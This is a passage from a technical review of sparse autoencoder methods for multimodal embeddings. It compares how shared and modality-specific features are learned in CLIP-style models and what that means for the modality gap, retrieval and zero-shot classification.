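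The last part requires a match between patches and tokens, which the data do not provide. Gu and colleagues compute one by optimal transport, a method for distributing a fixed amount of weight at the lowest cost. They look for a table Π, where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the weight between patch i and token j, that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\big(1-\cos(z_i^{\text{img}},z_j^{\text{txt}})\big)-\varepsilon H(\Pi)$$

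Each row and column of the table must add up to a fixed total. The first term favours pairs with similar shared codes, and the entropy H(Π) spreads the weight over several matches. For a photograph of two cats on a bed, most of the weight from patches that show fur should go to the token "cats". In the final version, tokens whose codes fit the picture poorly also receive less weight.

Gu and colleagues compared this design with one in which all features are shared, and measured R²:

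| Reconstruction | All features shared | Shared and private features |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches from their own codes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Text tokens from their own codes | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Image patches from the texts' shared features | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Text tokens from the images' shared features | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Private features improved all four values, including the two that use only shared features. Gu and colleagues conclude that the private features capture details of one modality that would otherwise interfere with the shared features. Captions still predict images much worse than images predict captions, which fits with captions leaving out most of what a photograph shows.

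To rebuild a token from an image, the method first uses the token's own code to decide which patches to combine, so the cross-reconstruction values are not pure predictions from the image. Shared features alone explain 0.27 of the variation in image patches, and private ones alone explain 0.24. These proportions are also hard to interpret, because Gu and colleagues fixed how many features of each kind can be active, and different limits would probably give different results.

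A separate test used the shared features to locate objects. The peak of the resulting heat map fell inside an annotated object box in 60% of cases, compared with 47% for a simpler version based on optimal transport alone. Since training did not use the boxes, this result is better evidence of common meaning than the reconstruction values are. Individual features can still be quite mixed. One that Gu and colleagues label "urban street scene" responds to traffic lights, pavements and stop signs, but its top terms also include "sandwich" and "drawer".

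A later design, in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also separates image, text and shared features, and the paper describes two ways a loss for agreement can fail. If the loss measures the squared difference between the shared codes of an image and a text, it reaches zero when all shared features are inactive and the image and text features reconstruct the inputs alone. If it measures cosine similarity, shared features that are always active at the same strength also minimize the loss. LUCID-SAE has some protection against both failures, because its shared codes must also reconstruct the other modality, and a constant code can predict only an average. Some shared features were still overused: in the text-to-image test, the most common one was active on 80% of inputs in the simpler version and 35% in the full method.

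## January 2026: Training matched images and captions to use the same features

Kaushik and colleagues kept one encoder matrix and one set of directions for both modalities and changed the training instead. Their autoencoder processes each image together with its caption, and an extra loss term favours codes in which both activate the same features. They motivate this loss with a theorem that every split dictionary has a counterpart with shared features. (The conference version of the paper has the title *Learning multimodal dictionary decompositions with group-sparse autoencoders*.)

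### Turning a split dictionary into a shared one

Suppose a dictionary can rebuild every embedding exactly with at most K active features. Kaushik and colleagues call it split if, for every image and every text,

$$\text{supp}(z^{\text{img}})\cap\text{supp}(z^{\text{txt}})=\emptyset$$

where supp(z) is the set of active features in the code z. The condition covers all codes with at most K features that rebuild the embeddings, not just the ones an encoder happens to choose. It is therefore very strict. In the earlier example with a dog outdoors, TopK chose no common feature for the photograph and the caption, but matching pursuit found a common one in the same dictionary, so that dictionary is not split in this sense.

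The theorem applies when n matching pairs each have a similarity above some positive number c, and a split dictionary of p features rebuilds them all with non-negative activations. In that case, a dictionary of p + n features can rebuild the same embeddings with at most K + 1 active features, and the new codes of every matching pair have a positive dot product.

The proof begins with the bridges of Papadimitriou and colleagues. In a split dictionary, the similarity between an image x and its caption y is a sum over pairs of different features, one from each code. If all their directions overlapped too little, the sum could not exceed c. At least one image feature i and one text feature j must therefore satisfy

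$$d_i\cdot d_j\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\|z^{\text{img}}\|_1\,\|z^{\text{txt}}\|_1}$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the activations in a code. The next step divides the text direction into a part along the image direction and a remainder r at a right angle to it:

$$d_j=(d_i\cdot d_j)\,d_i+\sqrt{1-(d_i\cdot d_j)^2}\;r$$

Once r is in the dictionary, $d_i$ and r can replace $d_j$ in the caption's reconstruction. The caption then has one more active feature than before and shares $d_i$ with its image. Repeating this for every pair gives the theorem.

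For example, the surfboard feature for images and the surfing feature for captions have a cosine of 0.4. If the surfboard feature has an activation of 0.8 on a photograph and the surfing feature has an activation of 0.5 on its caption, the caption's new code contains 0.2 of the surfboard feature and 0.46 of the remainder. The dot product of the two codes rises from 0 to 0.16, the same amount that the bridge contributed to the similarity of the embeddings.

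The theorem's weak point is the size of the new dictionary, which grows by one feature per data pair. For the three million pairs of CC3M, a dictionary of 8,192 features could grow to about three million. With two features per pair, no theorem is necessary, because a dictionary could store each image embedding as one direction and the remainder of its caption's embedding as another. Each image would then have one active feature and each caption two, and their codes would be as similar as their embeddings. Such a dictionary would exist for any set of positively correlated pairs, whether or not CLIP has concepts, and it would be useless for a new photograph.

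The growth could be much smaller if many pairs share the same bridges. The remainder r depends only on the two features, so all pairs connected by the surfboard and surfing features can use the same r. The proof does not establish whether a few thousand bridges would cover most pairs, which would have to be tested empirically.

The guarantee is also weak for matching. If each code has 32 equally strong features, the proof ensures a dot product of only c/1,024. The proof also doesn't cover wrong pairs, and the surfing caption now shares a feature with every photograph that activates the surfboard feature, including one of a surf shop. Kaushik and colleagues infer that the split is partly a bias of training on reconstruction alone, but they prove only that exact reconstruction of a fixed dataset does not require a split if the dictionary can grow and each code may use one more feature.

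### What sharing costs in active features

The earlier model of the gap, with an image at (0.6, 0.8u) and its caption at (−0.6, 0.8u), shows why the extra feature matters. Three dictionaries can rebuild C concepts exactly:

| Dictionary | Number of features | Active features | Dot product of matching codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per concept and modality | 2C | 1 | 0 |
| The same, extended as in the theorem | 3C | 1 for images, 2 for captions | 0.28 |
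| One direction per concept and one per modality | C + 2 | 2 | 0.64 |

If only one feature can be active per embedding, only the first dictionary reconstructs the embeddings fully. A single shared feature along u would miss the modality coordinate and leave a squared error of 0.36 for both the image and the caption. Training on reconstruction therefore favours separate image and text features, provided the dictionary has room for 2C features.

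When TopK allows two active features per embedding, the first and third dictionaries both have zero error. TopK does not reward using fewer features than allowed, so reconstruction no longer favours the split. Dictionary size can now favour sharing, because 1,000 concepts need 2,000 features if split and only 1,002 if shared. Dictionaries for CLIP commonly allow 20 to 50 active features, so one modality feature takes up only a small part of each code. If the gap were a single constant vector, sparsity alone would not explain why so many features are unimodal.

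### The loss, the offsets and the mask

The encoder subtracts a separate learned offset for each modality, $b_{\text{img}}$ or $b_{\text{txt}}$, and the decoder adds it back:

$$z^{\text{img}}=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W(x-b_{\text{img}})+c)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{img}}+\sum_i z_i^{\text{img}}d_i$$

Here c is the encoder's second offset. Texts use the same W, c and directions, with $b_{\text{txt}}$ in place of $b_{\text{img}}$. Training minimises

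$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\|y-\hat{y}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{(z_i^{\text{img}})^2+(z_i^{\text{txt}})^2}$$

The last term is the group-sparse loss. If an image activates one feature at 0.8 and its caption activates another at 0.8, the loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If both activate the same feature at 0.8, the loss is √(0.64 + 0.64), or about 1.13, which is 29% lower.

But smaller activations also lower the loss, and a large λ switches features off altogether. Kaushik and colleagues tried four values of λ and chose 0.05, the largest that kept an average of 32 features active. Lee and colleagues later proved that the loss can also reduce reconstruction accuracy when a concept has different directions in the two modalities.

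The full method adds a random mask that disables each feature with a fixed probability before TopK selection. An image and its caption share the same mask. With a probability of 0.2, the surfing feature is disabled while the surfboard feature remains available in 16% of cases. A surfing caption then has to use other features, and if the surfboard feature is among them, captions begin to shape its direction too. The mask also gives rarely selected features a chance to activate, which should keep more of them alive. Sharing the mask matters because with two independent masks, a feature that both the image and caption would otherwise use would be disabled for exactly one of them 32% of the time.

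### More bimodal features, and fewer dead ones

Kaushik and colleagues trained their main image dictionary on CLIP embeddings of CC3M. It has 8,192 features, 32 of them active at a time. They also trained what they believe are the first SAEs for a joint space of sound and text. These SAEs use a version of CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, fine-tuned on music. The researchers trained them on captioned 30-second clips from JamendoMaxCaps, with a mask probability of 0.1.

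To count bimodal features, they took 10,000 unseen pairs and checked whether each feature activated on at least one image and at least one text. The full method had the most bimodal features and the fewest inactive ones for both CLIP and CLAP. They give exact counts for three further combinations of embeddings and training data:

| Embeddings and training data | Method | Images only | Texts only | Both | Neither |
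|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | TopK SAE | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP, COCO | Full method | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | TopK SAE | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Full method | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | TopK SAE | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | Full method | 185 | 216 | 3,910 | 7,977 |

By this count, 65% of the features of an ordinary SAE on COCO are bimodal. The criterion is very loose, which may explain the apparent conflict with Papadimitriou and colleagues. A feature that activates on 500 photographs and one caption counts as bimodal, even though its modality score could be 0.998. The counts are better for comparing methods than for estimating how many features the modalities share.

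The gain also comes from different sources. On COCO, the number of unimodal features falls by more than half. With SigLIP2 it falls by only 383, while bimodal features increase by 3,766 and inactive ones decrease by 3,383. AIMv2 shows the same pattern. In both cases, the method mostly adds bimodal features to a dictionary that would otherwise have thousands of inactive ones, and leaves nearly as many unimodal features as before.

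Activating on both modalities does not guarantee a common meaning, so Kaushik and colleagues introduced the multimodal monosemanticity score (MMS). If a feature has activation $a_i$ on image i and $b_j$ on text j, its score is

$$\text{MMS}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the image and the text according to a different model. Suppose a feature has activations of 0.8 and 0.2 on two images and 0.5 on one caption, and the images' similarities to the caption are 0.3 and 0.1. The score is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. A feature that never activates on one of the modalities gets 0. Because the score is an average, it doesn't measure how balanced a feature is: a thousand photographs of dogs and a single fitting caption are enough for a good score.

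With CLIP and CLAP, the group-sparse dictionaries had many more high-scoring features than the plain SAE, and the mask increased the number further. The improvement was small or absent when *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* compared the methods on vectors from the middle layers of chatbots that accept images. The group-sparse dictionary raised the average image-text MMS from 0.160 to 0.172 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and in InternVL3-8B it scored slightly below the plain SAE (0.182 against 0.184).

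### Classification with sparse codes

Kaushik and colleagues used zero-shot classification to measure how much information image and text codes share. They encoded the images and class descriptions as sparse codes and compared those instead of the embeddings. They stress that the test measures alignment and that sparse codes are not preferable to embeddings for classification.

| Codes or embeddings | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
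|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.657 | 0.277 | 0.178 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.587 | 0.166 | 0.185 |
| Group-sparse loss and two offsets | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| Full method, with mask | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

A fully split dictionary would give chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The ordinary TopK SAE scores far higher, so its images and texts must share many informative features. Real dictionaries are therefore far from meeting the formal definition of a split.

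The full method recovers 71% of the accuracy that the TopK SAE loses on CIFAR-10, 51% on CIFAR-100 and only 18% on ImageNet. The shared features preserve coarse categories such as "ship" or "frog" much better than ImageNet's thousand finer ones. Some of the remaining loss may come from sparsity itself, because 32 active features cannot preserve everything in an embedding.

The Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct at several levels of sparsity at once, is an unfair comparison because it was trained on either images alone or texts alone. Kaushik and colleagues took it unchanged from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*.

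The method helped less on the two CIFAR tests with other image-text models. With SigLIP2, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 0.918 with the plain SAE to 0.906 with the full method, though ImageNet accuracy rose from 0.451 to 0.481. With AIMv2, ImageNet accuracy rose from 0.443 to 0.522, a slightly larger gain than with CLIP.

Further dictionaries for CLIP, with a weaker loss (λ = 0.01) and a mask probability of 0.05, show how the gain depends on the number of active features. These are ImageNet accuracies with 4,096 features:

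| Active features | TopK SAE | Full method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.295 | 0.321 | 0.026 |
| 32 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.049 |
| 64 | 0.326 | 0.436 | 0.110 |

The gain also grows with the budget in dictionaries half and twice this size. This is consistent with the idea that sharing requires extra active features, which a larger budget allows, but doesn't prove it, because a larger budget also lets the codes carry more information.

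In music, the sparse codes perform nearly as well as the original embeddings at recognising genres (GTZAN), recognising instruments (NSynth) and finding the right track for a caption (FMACaps). The last task is scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right track always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Codes or embeddings | Genres | Instruments | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
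| TopK SAE | 0.376 | 0.265 | 0.023 |
| Group-sparse loss and two offsets | 0.705 | 0.303 | 0.050 |
| Full method, with mask | 0.672 | 0.354 | 0.061 |
| CLAP embeddings | 0.710 | 0.339 | 0.075 |

The full method slightly beats CLAP on instruments. But CLAP itself does poorly at instruments and retrieval, so there was less performance to lose than with CLIP on ImageNet. The mask lowered accuracy on genres.

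Lee and colleagues repeated the image experiment with another CLIP model, and ImageNet accuracy again rose, from 15.7% to 26.6%. The squared reconstruction error on ImageNet also rose, from 0.118 to 0.134. They then looked for the single feature that best indicates each of 65 kinds of object, once in images and once in captions. The image and caption features were the same for 16 kinds of object in the plain SAE, but for only five with the group-sparse loss. Accuracy could still rise if the loss spreads a category over several shared features, because classification compares whole codes. But the small number of matches makes it doubtful that the method usually produces one clean feature for dogs in both photographs and captions.

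### How much the separate offsets contribute

The group-sparse SAE differs from the plain SAE in two ways. It adds group sparsity, and it has a separate offset for each modality, while the plain SAE uses one offset for both. Kaushik and colleagues did not test a plain SAE with two offsets or a group-sparse SAE with one, so we cannot tell from their results how much each change contributes.

In principle, two offsets could do a great deal. Like centring, offsets of (0.6, 0) for images and (−0.6, 0) for texts reduce both embeddings in the model to 0.8u, so sharing no longer costs an extra active feature. The offsets can even reverse the effect of the loss:

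| Offsets | Group-sparse loss, split | Group-sparse loss, shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| One offset, at zero | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| One offset per modality | 1.60 | 1.13 |

With a single offset, the shared dictionary has the higher loss because it also needs the two modality features. This disadvantage shrinks as embeddings combine more concepts, because each embedding still needs only one modality feature. If each embedding combines five or more equally strong concepts, the shared dictionary has the lower loss even with a single offset.

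The experiments give only indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues describe their version as an ordinary shared SAE with the extra loss, so it apparently had one offset. It still improved classification considerably, so the loss can work without separate offsets. But the strength of the loss seems to matter little. With 8,192 features, the group-sparse SAE of Kaushik and colleagues was 4.6 percentage points better on ImageNet than the plain one at λ = 0.01, and 5.1 points better at λ = 0.05. Either a weak loss is enough, or the offsets account for part of the gain.

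Offsets can remove only the difference between the means, and Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *COMET* that this is just one part of the gap in another CLAP model. They subtracted the average audio and text embeddings, then looked for pairs of directions, one for audio and one for text, along which matching recordings and captions vary together. The first 100 of 1,024 pairs accounted for nearly all the similarity that came from matched directions, and the audio and text directions largely coincided only among these pairs. Yet text embeddings still had an average length of 0.34 along the other 924 pairs, compared with 0.85 in total, and audio embeddings were similar. An SAE has to represent this remainder too, and offsets do not make it more alike in the two modalities, so some unimodal features are to be expected even with ideal offsets.

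### Naming features with words

If a feature has the same meaning in both modalities, a word can serve as its name. Kaushik and colleagues tried this on a classifier that detects blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. It multiplies a CLIP embedding x by a learned vector θ, and a large result means "blonde". Replacing x by its sparse sum gives

$$\theta\cdot x\approx\sum_i z_i\,(\theta\cdot d_i)$$

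so features with a large θ·dᵢ push the result towards "blonde". Each feature received the name of the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was closest to its direction, from the same vocabulary that SpLiCE uses.

With the full method, the top seven names included "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "young blonde", which also suggests that the classifier relies on gender. The plain SAE produced "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". "Golden retriever" appeared in both lists. This comparison covers only one classifier and seven features per dictionary. The ranking also leaves out the activation $z_i$, so a text-only feature could rank high even if it never activates on a photograph and so has no influence on the classifier.

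In *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in SAEs trained on the audio embeddings of two music-text models. When they selected features by similarity to a word such as "piano", those features often did not activate on recordings with that tag. A small classifier using only these features recognised the tags at about chance level. It did much better with features chosen to jointly reconstruct the word's embedding while staying close to real audio embeddings. These SAEs were trained without text, so the failure may be milder in a group-sparse dictionary, but a plausible name is still not enough to show what a feature does in the other modality.

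Changing a feature's activation is a more direct test. Kaushik and colleagues encoded the request "A peaceful song" with the CLAP dictionary, increased the activation of a feature named "violin", and searched for the closest recording. With an increase of 0.5, the search returned a piece with a violin in the background, and with 1.5, one with a violin as the main instrument. The feature therefore carries information about violins from text to audio. Kaushik and colleagues did not compare this method with adding the embedding of the word "violin" to the request, which might have the same effect without a dictionary.

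## February 2026: Requiring shared features to be equally strong in both modalities

The group-sparse loss favours codes in which an image and its caption activate the same features, but a feature may still be much stronger in one modality than in the other. Dhimoïla and colleagues start from the stricter idea that a feature for a concept shared by images and texts should have the same average energy in both. They added a loss term for this to a matching pursuit autoencoder and trained it on six image-text models. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of the one from 2025. Most features in their dictionaries are bimodal, and they argue that these features are responsible for matching images with texts.

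### One list of concepts behind an image and its caption

Their model treats an image and its caption as two renderings of one concept vector c. Each entry of c gives the strength of one concept, the entries are independent of one another, and nearly all of them are zero. For a rabbit leaping through a sunlit forest, the non-zero entries might stand for "rabbit", "forest", "light" and "running". One function turns c into a picture and another turns it into a text:

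$$\text{image}=g_{\text{img}}(c),\qquad \text{text}=g_{\text{txt}}(c)$$

CLIP compresses both results into embeddings, and the autoencoder should lead from either embedding back to c.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee this. When the functions are non-linear, infinitely many different lists of concepts can explain the same data, and knowing which inputs are images and which are texts is not enough to single out the right one. Some further assumption has to select among them. Dhimoïla and colleagues propose the Iso-Energy Assumption, which requires for every shared feature k that

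$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}\big[z_k^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

Features for modality-specific information are exempt. With the squared version of the modality score, a feature that meets the condition scores exactly 0.5.

Equal energy does not prove that a feature means the same thing in both modalities. A feature could activate at 0.5 on a tenth of images, all of dogs, and at 0.5 on a tenth of captions, all about football, and still meet the condition. A shared concept can also violate it, because captions leave things out. Suppose the sky is visible in half of all photographs but only one caption in twenty mentions it. A sky feature that is equally strong whenever it activates would have ten times as much energy on images as on texts. Its score would be 0.91, which still counts as bimodal under the 0.95 threshold. The model excludes such omissions by deriving both renderings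 from the same c.

### The alignment loss

The new loss term is the average cosine similarity between the sparse codes of matching images and captions. For a batch of b pairs, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{z_i^{\text{img}}\cdot z_i^{\text{txt}}}{\|z_i^{\text{img}}\|\,\|z_i^{\text{txt}}\|}$$

where the first part is the usual reconstruction loss and β sets the strength of the alignment. This asks for more than the assumption does. If the codes of every pair point in the same direction, each feature has the same share of the code in both modalities. Equal energies, however, are possible even when the codes of matching pairs have nothing in common.

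In the earlier model of the gap, a dictionary with separate image and text features gives matching codes a cosine of 0, and one with shared concept features gives them a cosine of 0.64. Both dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings exactly, and even a tiny β favours the one with shared features.

Dhimoïla and colleagues used a β of about 0.0001, so raising the average cosine from 0 to 1 would lower the loss by only about 0.0001. On real embeddings from the smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32), sharing raised the squared error from 0.141 to 0.163. Sharing could still lower the total loss if training averages the error over the embedding's 512 coordinates, because the increase of 0.022 would then count as only about 0.00004.

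The useful range of β is narrow. Below 0.0001 the term had almost no effect, and above 0.001 it always produced features that were active on every input. Such a constant feature is an easy way to lower the loss. If every code has an activation of 0.8 on this feature and its other activations have a combined length of 0.6, the cosine is at least 0.64 for any image and any text, matching or not, provided no activation is negative. The feature has equal energy in both modalities, but using it to pick the right caption would work no better than chance. To avoid this, Dhimoïla and colleagues choose the largest β that lowers R² by less than 0.05, and they report no constant features under this rule. They list the sensitivity to β as a limitation of the method.

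### A test with known features

Real embeddings come without a list of true concepts, so Dhimoïla and colleagues first made artificial ones, with 20 active features each and with cosine similarities that resemble CLIP's. In one dataset, each concept had different directions for images and for texts, with a cosine only 0.1 above the average similarity of a matching pair. In the other, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.999. They trained a plain matching pursuit autoencoder and an aligned one on each dataset:

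| True directions of a shared concept | Autoencoder | Distance from true directions (lower is better) | Matching accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for images and texts | Plain | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different for images and texts | Aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Nearly identical | Plain | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Nearly identical | Aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |

Matching accuracy is the average cosine similarity between the activations of each learned feature and its paired true feature over the data. All four autoencoders had an R² of at least 0.99. The plain one therefore reconstructed the second dataset almost perfectly while learning unimodal features that the dataset did not contain. This is strong evidence that a split dictionary can come from the method alone.

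The alignment loss fixed the directions but only part of the activations. Its matching accuracy of 0.52 is well above 0.29 but far below the 0.81 on the other dataset. The first two rows support the claim that the loss does not create bimodal features where none exist, but they cover only directions that are far apart. Merging two directions reduces accuracy less when they are close, so the loss is more likely to merge an image feature with a text feature if their cosine is, for example, 0.8.

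### Six models and four measures

For the main experiment, Dhimoïla and colleagues used one million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M to train a plain and an aligned dictionary for each of six models: two CLIP models, two OpenCLIP models, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Each dictionary had eight features per embedding dimension and 20 active features. All six models have separate encoders for images and texts, so it is an open question whether the results carry over to models that process the two together.

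They compared the dictionaries on four measures:

- Probing accuracy tests whether a feature's direction fits its activations. A unimodal feature scores well if its direction separates images from texts, and a bimodal one if its direction does so no better than chance. The result is an average weighted by energy.
- The alignment ratio ρ uses the bridge scores of Papadimitriou and colleagues. It divides the total for pairs with at least one bimodal feature by the total for pairs in which both are unimodal.
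- Functional and distributional agreement (FDA) ignores which image belongs to which caption. Optimal transport matches the features by direction, weighted by their energy on images and on texts. FDA then compares the bimodal features' part in the resulting similarity with their part in the energy. If they hold half of the energy and take part in 80% of the similarity, FDA is 4.
- The recall drop is the recall@1 of the full reconstructions minus the recall@1 after deleting all unimodal features, among 256 pairs.

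Each cell gives the plain dictionary first and the aligned one second:

| Model | R² | Probing accuracy | ρ | FDA | Recall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859, 0.837 | 0.847, 0.915 | 0.327, 4.232 | 2.6, 4.6 | 0.224, 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793, 0.787 | 0.843, 0.868 | 1.566, 4.086 | 3.9, 4.8 | 0.039, 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.754, 0.742 | 0.849, 0.880 | 4.072, 16.02 | 4.4, 8.2 | 0.037, 0.018 |
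| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.755, 0.747 | 0.845, 0.873 | 8.737, 16.58 | 9.8, 16.5 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788, 0.784 | 0.897, 0.899 | 1.370, 2.182 | 8.8, 35.0 | 0.023, 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884, 0.885 | 0.886, 0.903 | 0.713, 1.475 | 8.2, 18.2 | 0.007, −0.006 |

The aligned dictionary is better on all four measures for every model, and R² hardly changes. But Dhimoïla and colleagues overstate the results. The increase in ρ is thirteenfold for the smaller CLIP model but only 1.6- to 3.9-fold for the other five, although they describe it as more than an order of magnitude across models. Pairs of unimodal features still supply 40% of the bridge total in the aligned dictionary for SigLIP2 and 31% in the one for SigLIP, which is too much to support their conclusion that bimodal features drive the alignment almost entirely.

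Some increase in ρ is expected, because the alignment loss directly favours codes in which a matching image and caption activate the same features. The recall drop is better evidence, since training never compares right captions with wrong ones. For five of the models, deleting the aligned dictionary's unimodal features lowers recall by at most about two percentage points. For the smaller CLIP model it lowers recall by 12.5 points, so some of its unimodal features clearly help with matching. For the larger OpenCLIP model, deleting the plain dictionary's unimodal features lowers recall by only 0.1 points, which leaves the alignment loss almost nothing to improve.

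If deleting the unimodal features barely lowers retrieval accuracy, the bimodal features are sufficient for retrieval. Dhimoïla and colleagues infer that the unimodal features contain no cross-modal information, but they could instead duplicate information in the bimodal features. Deleting the bimodal features would distinguish the two cases. The inference would hold if retrieval accuracy with only the unimodal features were near chance (0.4% with 256 candidates).

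The probing test showed that a significant number of unimodal features in the plain dictionaries had directions that pointed towards the wrong modality. For example, a feature active only on images could have higher dot products with texts than with images. This can happen in matching pursuit because later features respond to the residual, from which the encoder has already subtracted the strongest image component. Adding the alignment loss almost eliminated such features.

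### The choice of encoder matters as much as the loss

The plain dictionaries in this comparison use matching pursuit. This encoder gives the most accurate reconstructions, but it has the largest drop in recall of any encoder on CLIP ViT-B/32. Dhimoïla and colleagues also trained dictionaries with four other encoders on that model, including JumpReLU, which sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

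| Encoder | ρ, smaller dictionary | Recall drop, smaller dictionary | ρ, larger dictionary | Recall drop, larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 0.134 | 1.71 | −0.024 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 0.06 | 1.41 | 0.028 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 0.05 | 1.77 | 0.024 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 0.05 | 2.71 | 0.089 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Matching pursuit with alignment loss | 4.23 | 0.12 | 2.69 | 0.052 |

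The smaller dictionaries have eight features per dimension and 20 active features, and the larger ones have 64 and 50. In the smaller dictionary, deleting the unimodal features lowers retrieval by 0.05 for a plain TopK autoencoder, less than half the drop for the aligned one. In the larger dictionary, deleting the ReLU autoencoder's unimodal features slightly improves retrieval. If the aim is to be able to delete unimodal features without hurting retrieval, changing the encoder helps at least as much as adding the alignment loss.

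The comparison is not entirely fair to matching pursuit. Its R² in the larger dictionary is 0.93, against 0.72 for ReLU, and ReLU's poorer reconstructions may have less retrieval performance to lose. Dhimoïla and colleagues do not report the starting recall for each encoder. They also did not combine the alignment loss with TopK. Lee and colleagues later did, and retrieval with the sparse codes got slightly worse on average.

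The loss also made the dictionaries less reproducible, although Dhimoïla and colleagues justify their assumption partly by the hope that it would lead to more stable solutions. The average distance between dictionaries from different random seeds rose from 0.15 to 0.22 for the smaller dictionaries and from 0.26 to 0.32 for the larger ones.

### A few strong features act as biases

In the aligned dictionaries, most features are bimodal and have moderate energy, while a few unimodal features have very high energy. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the strong text-only features have an average cosine of 0.96 with one another, and that no two of them are ever active on the same input. Half of all inputs are texts, and these features are together active on 46% of all inputs, so about nine texts in ten activate exactly one member of this family. Image-only features form a similar family.

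Each family therefore acts roughly like a single constant vector, which Dhimoïla and colleagues call a modality bias. The encoder subtracts something close to the average text embedding from each text and then encodes what is left. Matching pursuit makes this pattern possible because it can hold near-duplicates of a direction without penalty. The pattern appeared in every matching pursuit dictionary they trained, with or without the alignment loss, so the loss does not cause it.

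Some of these strong features respond to recognisable subjects, such as logos and electronic devices for image-only features and news for text-only ones. Other unimodal features respond to sports, badly cropped pictures, traditional holidays and lists of names. Bad cropping is plausibly a property of images alone, but both pictures and captions can be about sports or holidays. One text-only feature, for ink cartridges and birthdays, also activated weakly on matching images. These examples suggest that unimodal features encode some content as well as modality, which is consistent with the smaller CLIP model's loss of recall.

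### Removing the unimodal features

If unimodal features cause the gap, deleting them should close it. Dhimoïla and colleagues multiply each sparse code by a mask that is 1 for bimodal features and 0 for unimodal ones, and rebuild the embedding from what remains:

$$\tilde{x}=\sum_i \delta_i\, z_i\, d_i,\qquad \delta_i\in\{0,1\}$$

They needed a measure that also detects differences in shape, which the distance of means and linear separability can miss. They borrowed one from research on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. For each image and each text, they compute the distance to the tenth-nearest image embedding. They then find the cutoff that best separates images from texts by this distance. The score is the accuracy of that cutoff, so 0.5 means that texts lie as close to the images as other images do, and 1 means that every text lies further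 away. For CLIP, they obtained:

| Treatment | Distance of means | Linear separability | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Subtracting each modality's average | 0.00 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Removing the component along Δ | 0.00 | 50% | 0.89 |
| Zeroing the coordinates that Schrodi and colleagues identified | 0.22 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Deleting unimodal features | 0.01 | 50% | 0.63 |

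Subtracting each modality's average leaves the out-of-distribution score almost unchanged because it moves all embeddings of that modality by the same vector. If images and texts vary mostly in different directions, they still do afterwards, and a text remains far from every image. Deleting features can also remove this variation. Dhimoïla and colleagues claim in their abstract that unimodal features "fully explain the modality gap", which is still too strong for a score of 0.63. The claim should also be reported with the effect on retrieval, because mapping every embedding to the same point would close the gap completely and destroy all matching.

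The following changes are averages over the six models, in percentage points, compared with the full reconstructions:

| Treatment | Recall@1 on LAION | Recall@1 on COCO | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each modality's average | +1.0 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Moving both averages to their midpoint | −8.4 | −11.1 | −2.5 |
| Deleting unimodal features | −2.6 | −5.2 | +0.7 |

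The second row is the shift of Liang and colleagues, which Dhimoïla and colleagues use as the baseline in their main text. For the larger CLIP model on LAION, recall@1 was 0.909 for the full reconstructions, 0.798 after the shift and 0.891 after deleting unimodal features. But the shift is a weak baseline. After centring, it adds the same vector m to every image and text, which adds a term y·m to the similarity that favours some captions regardless of the image. Replacing m, the midpoint, with a random vector does nearly as much damage. Centring alone gives better retrieval and classification than deleting features, though it barely changes the out-of-distribution score.

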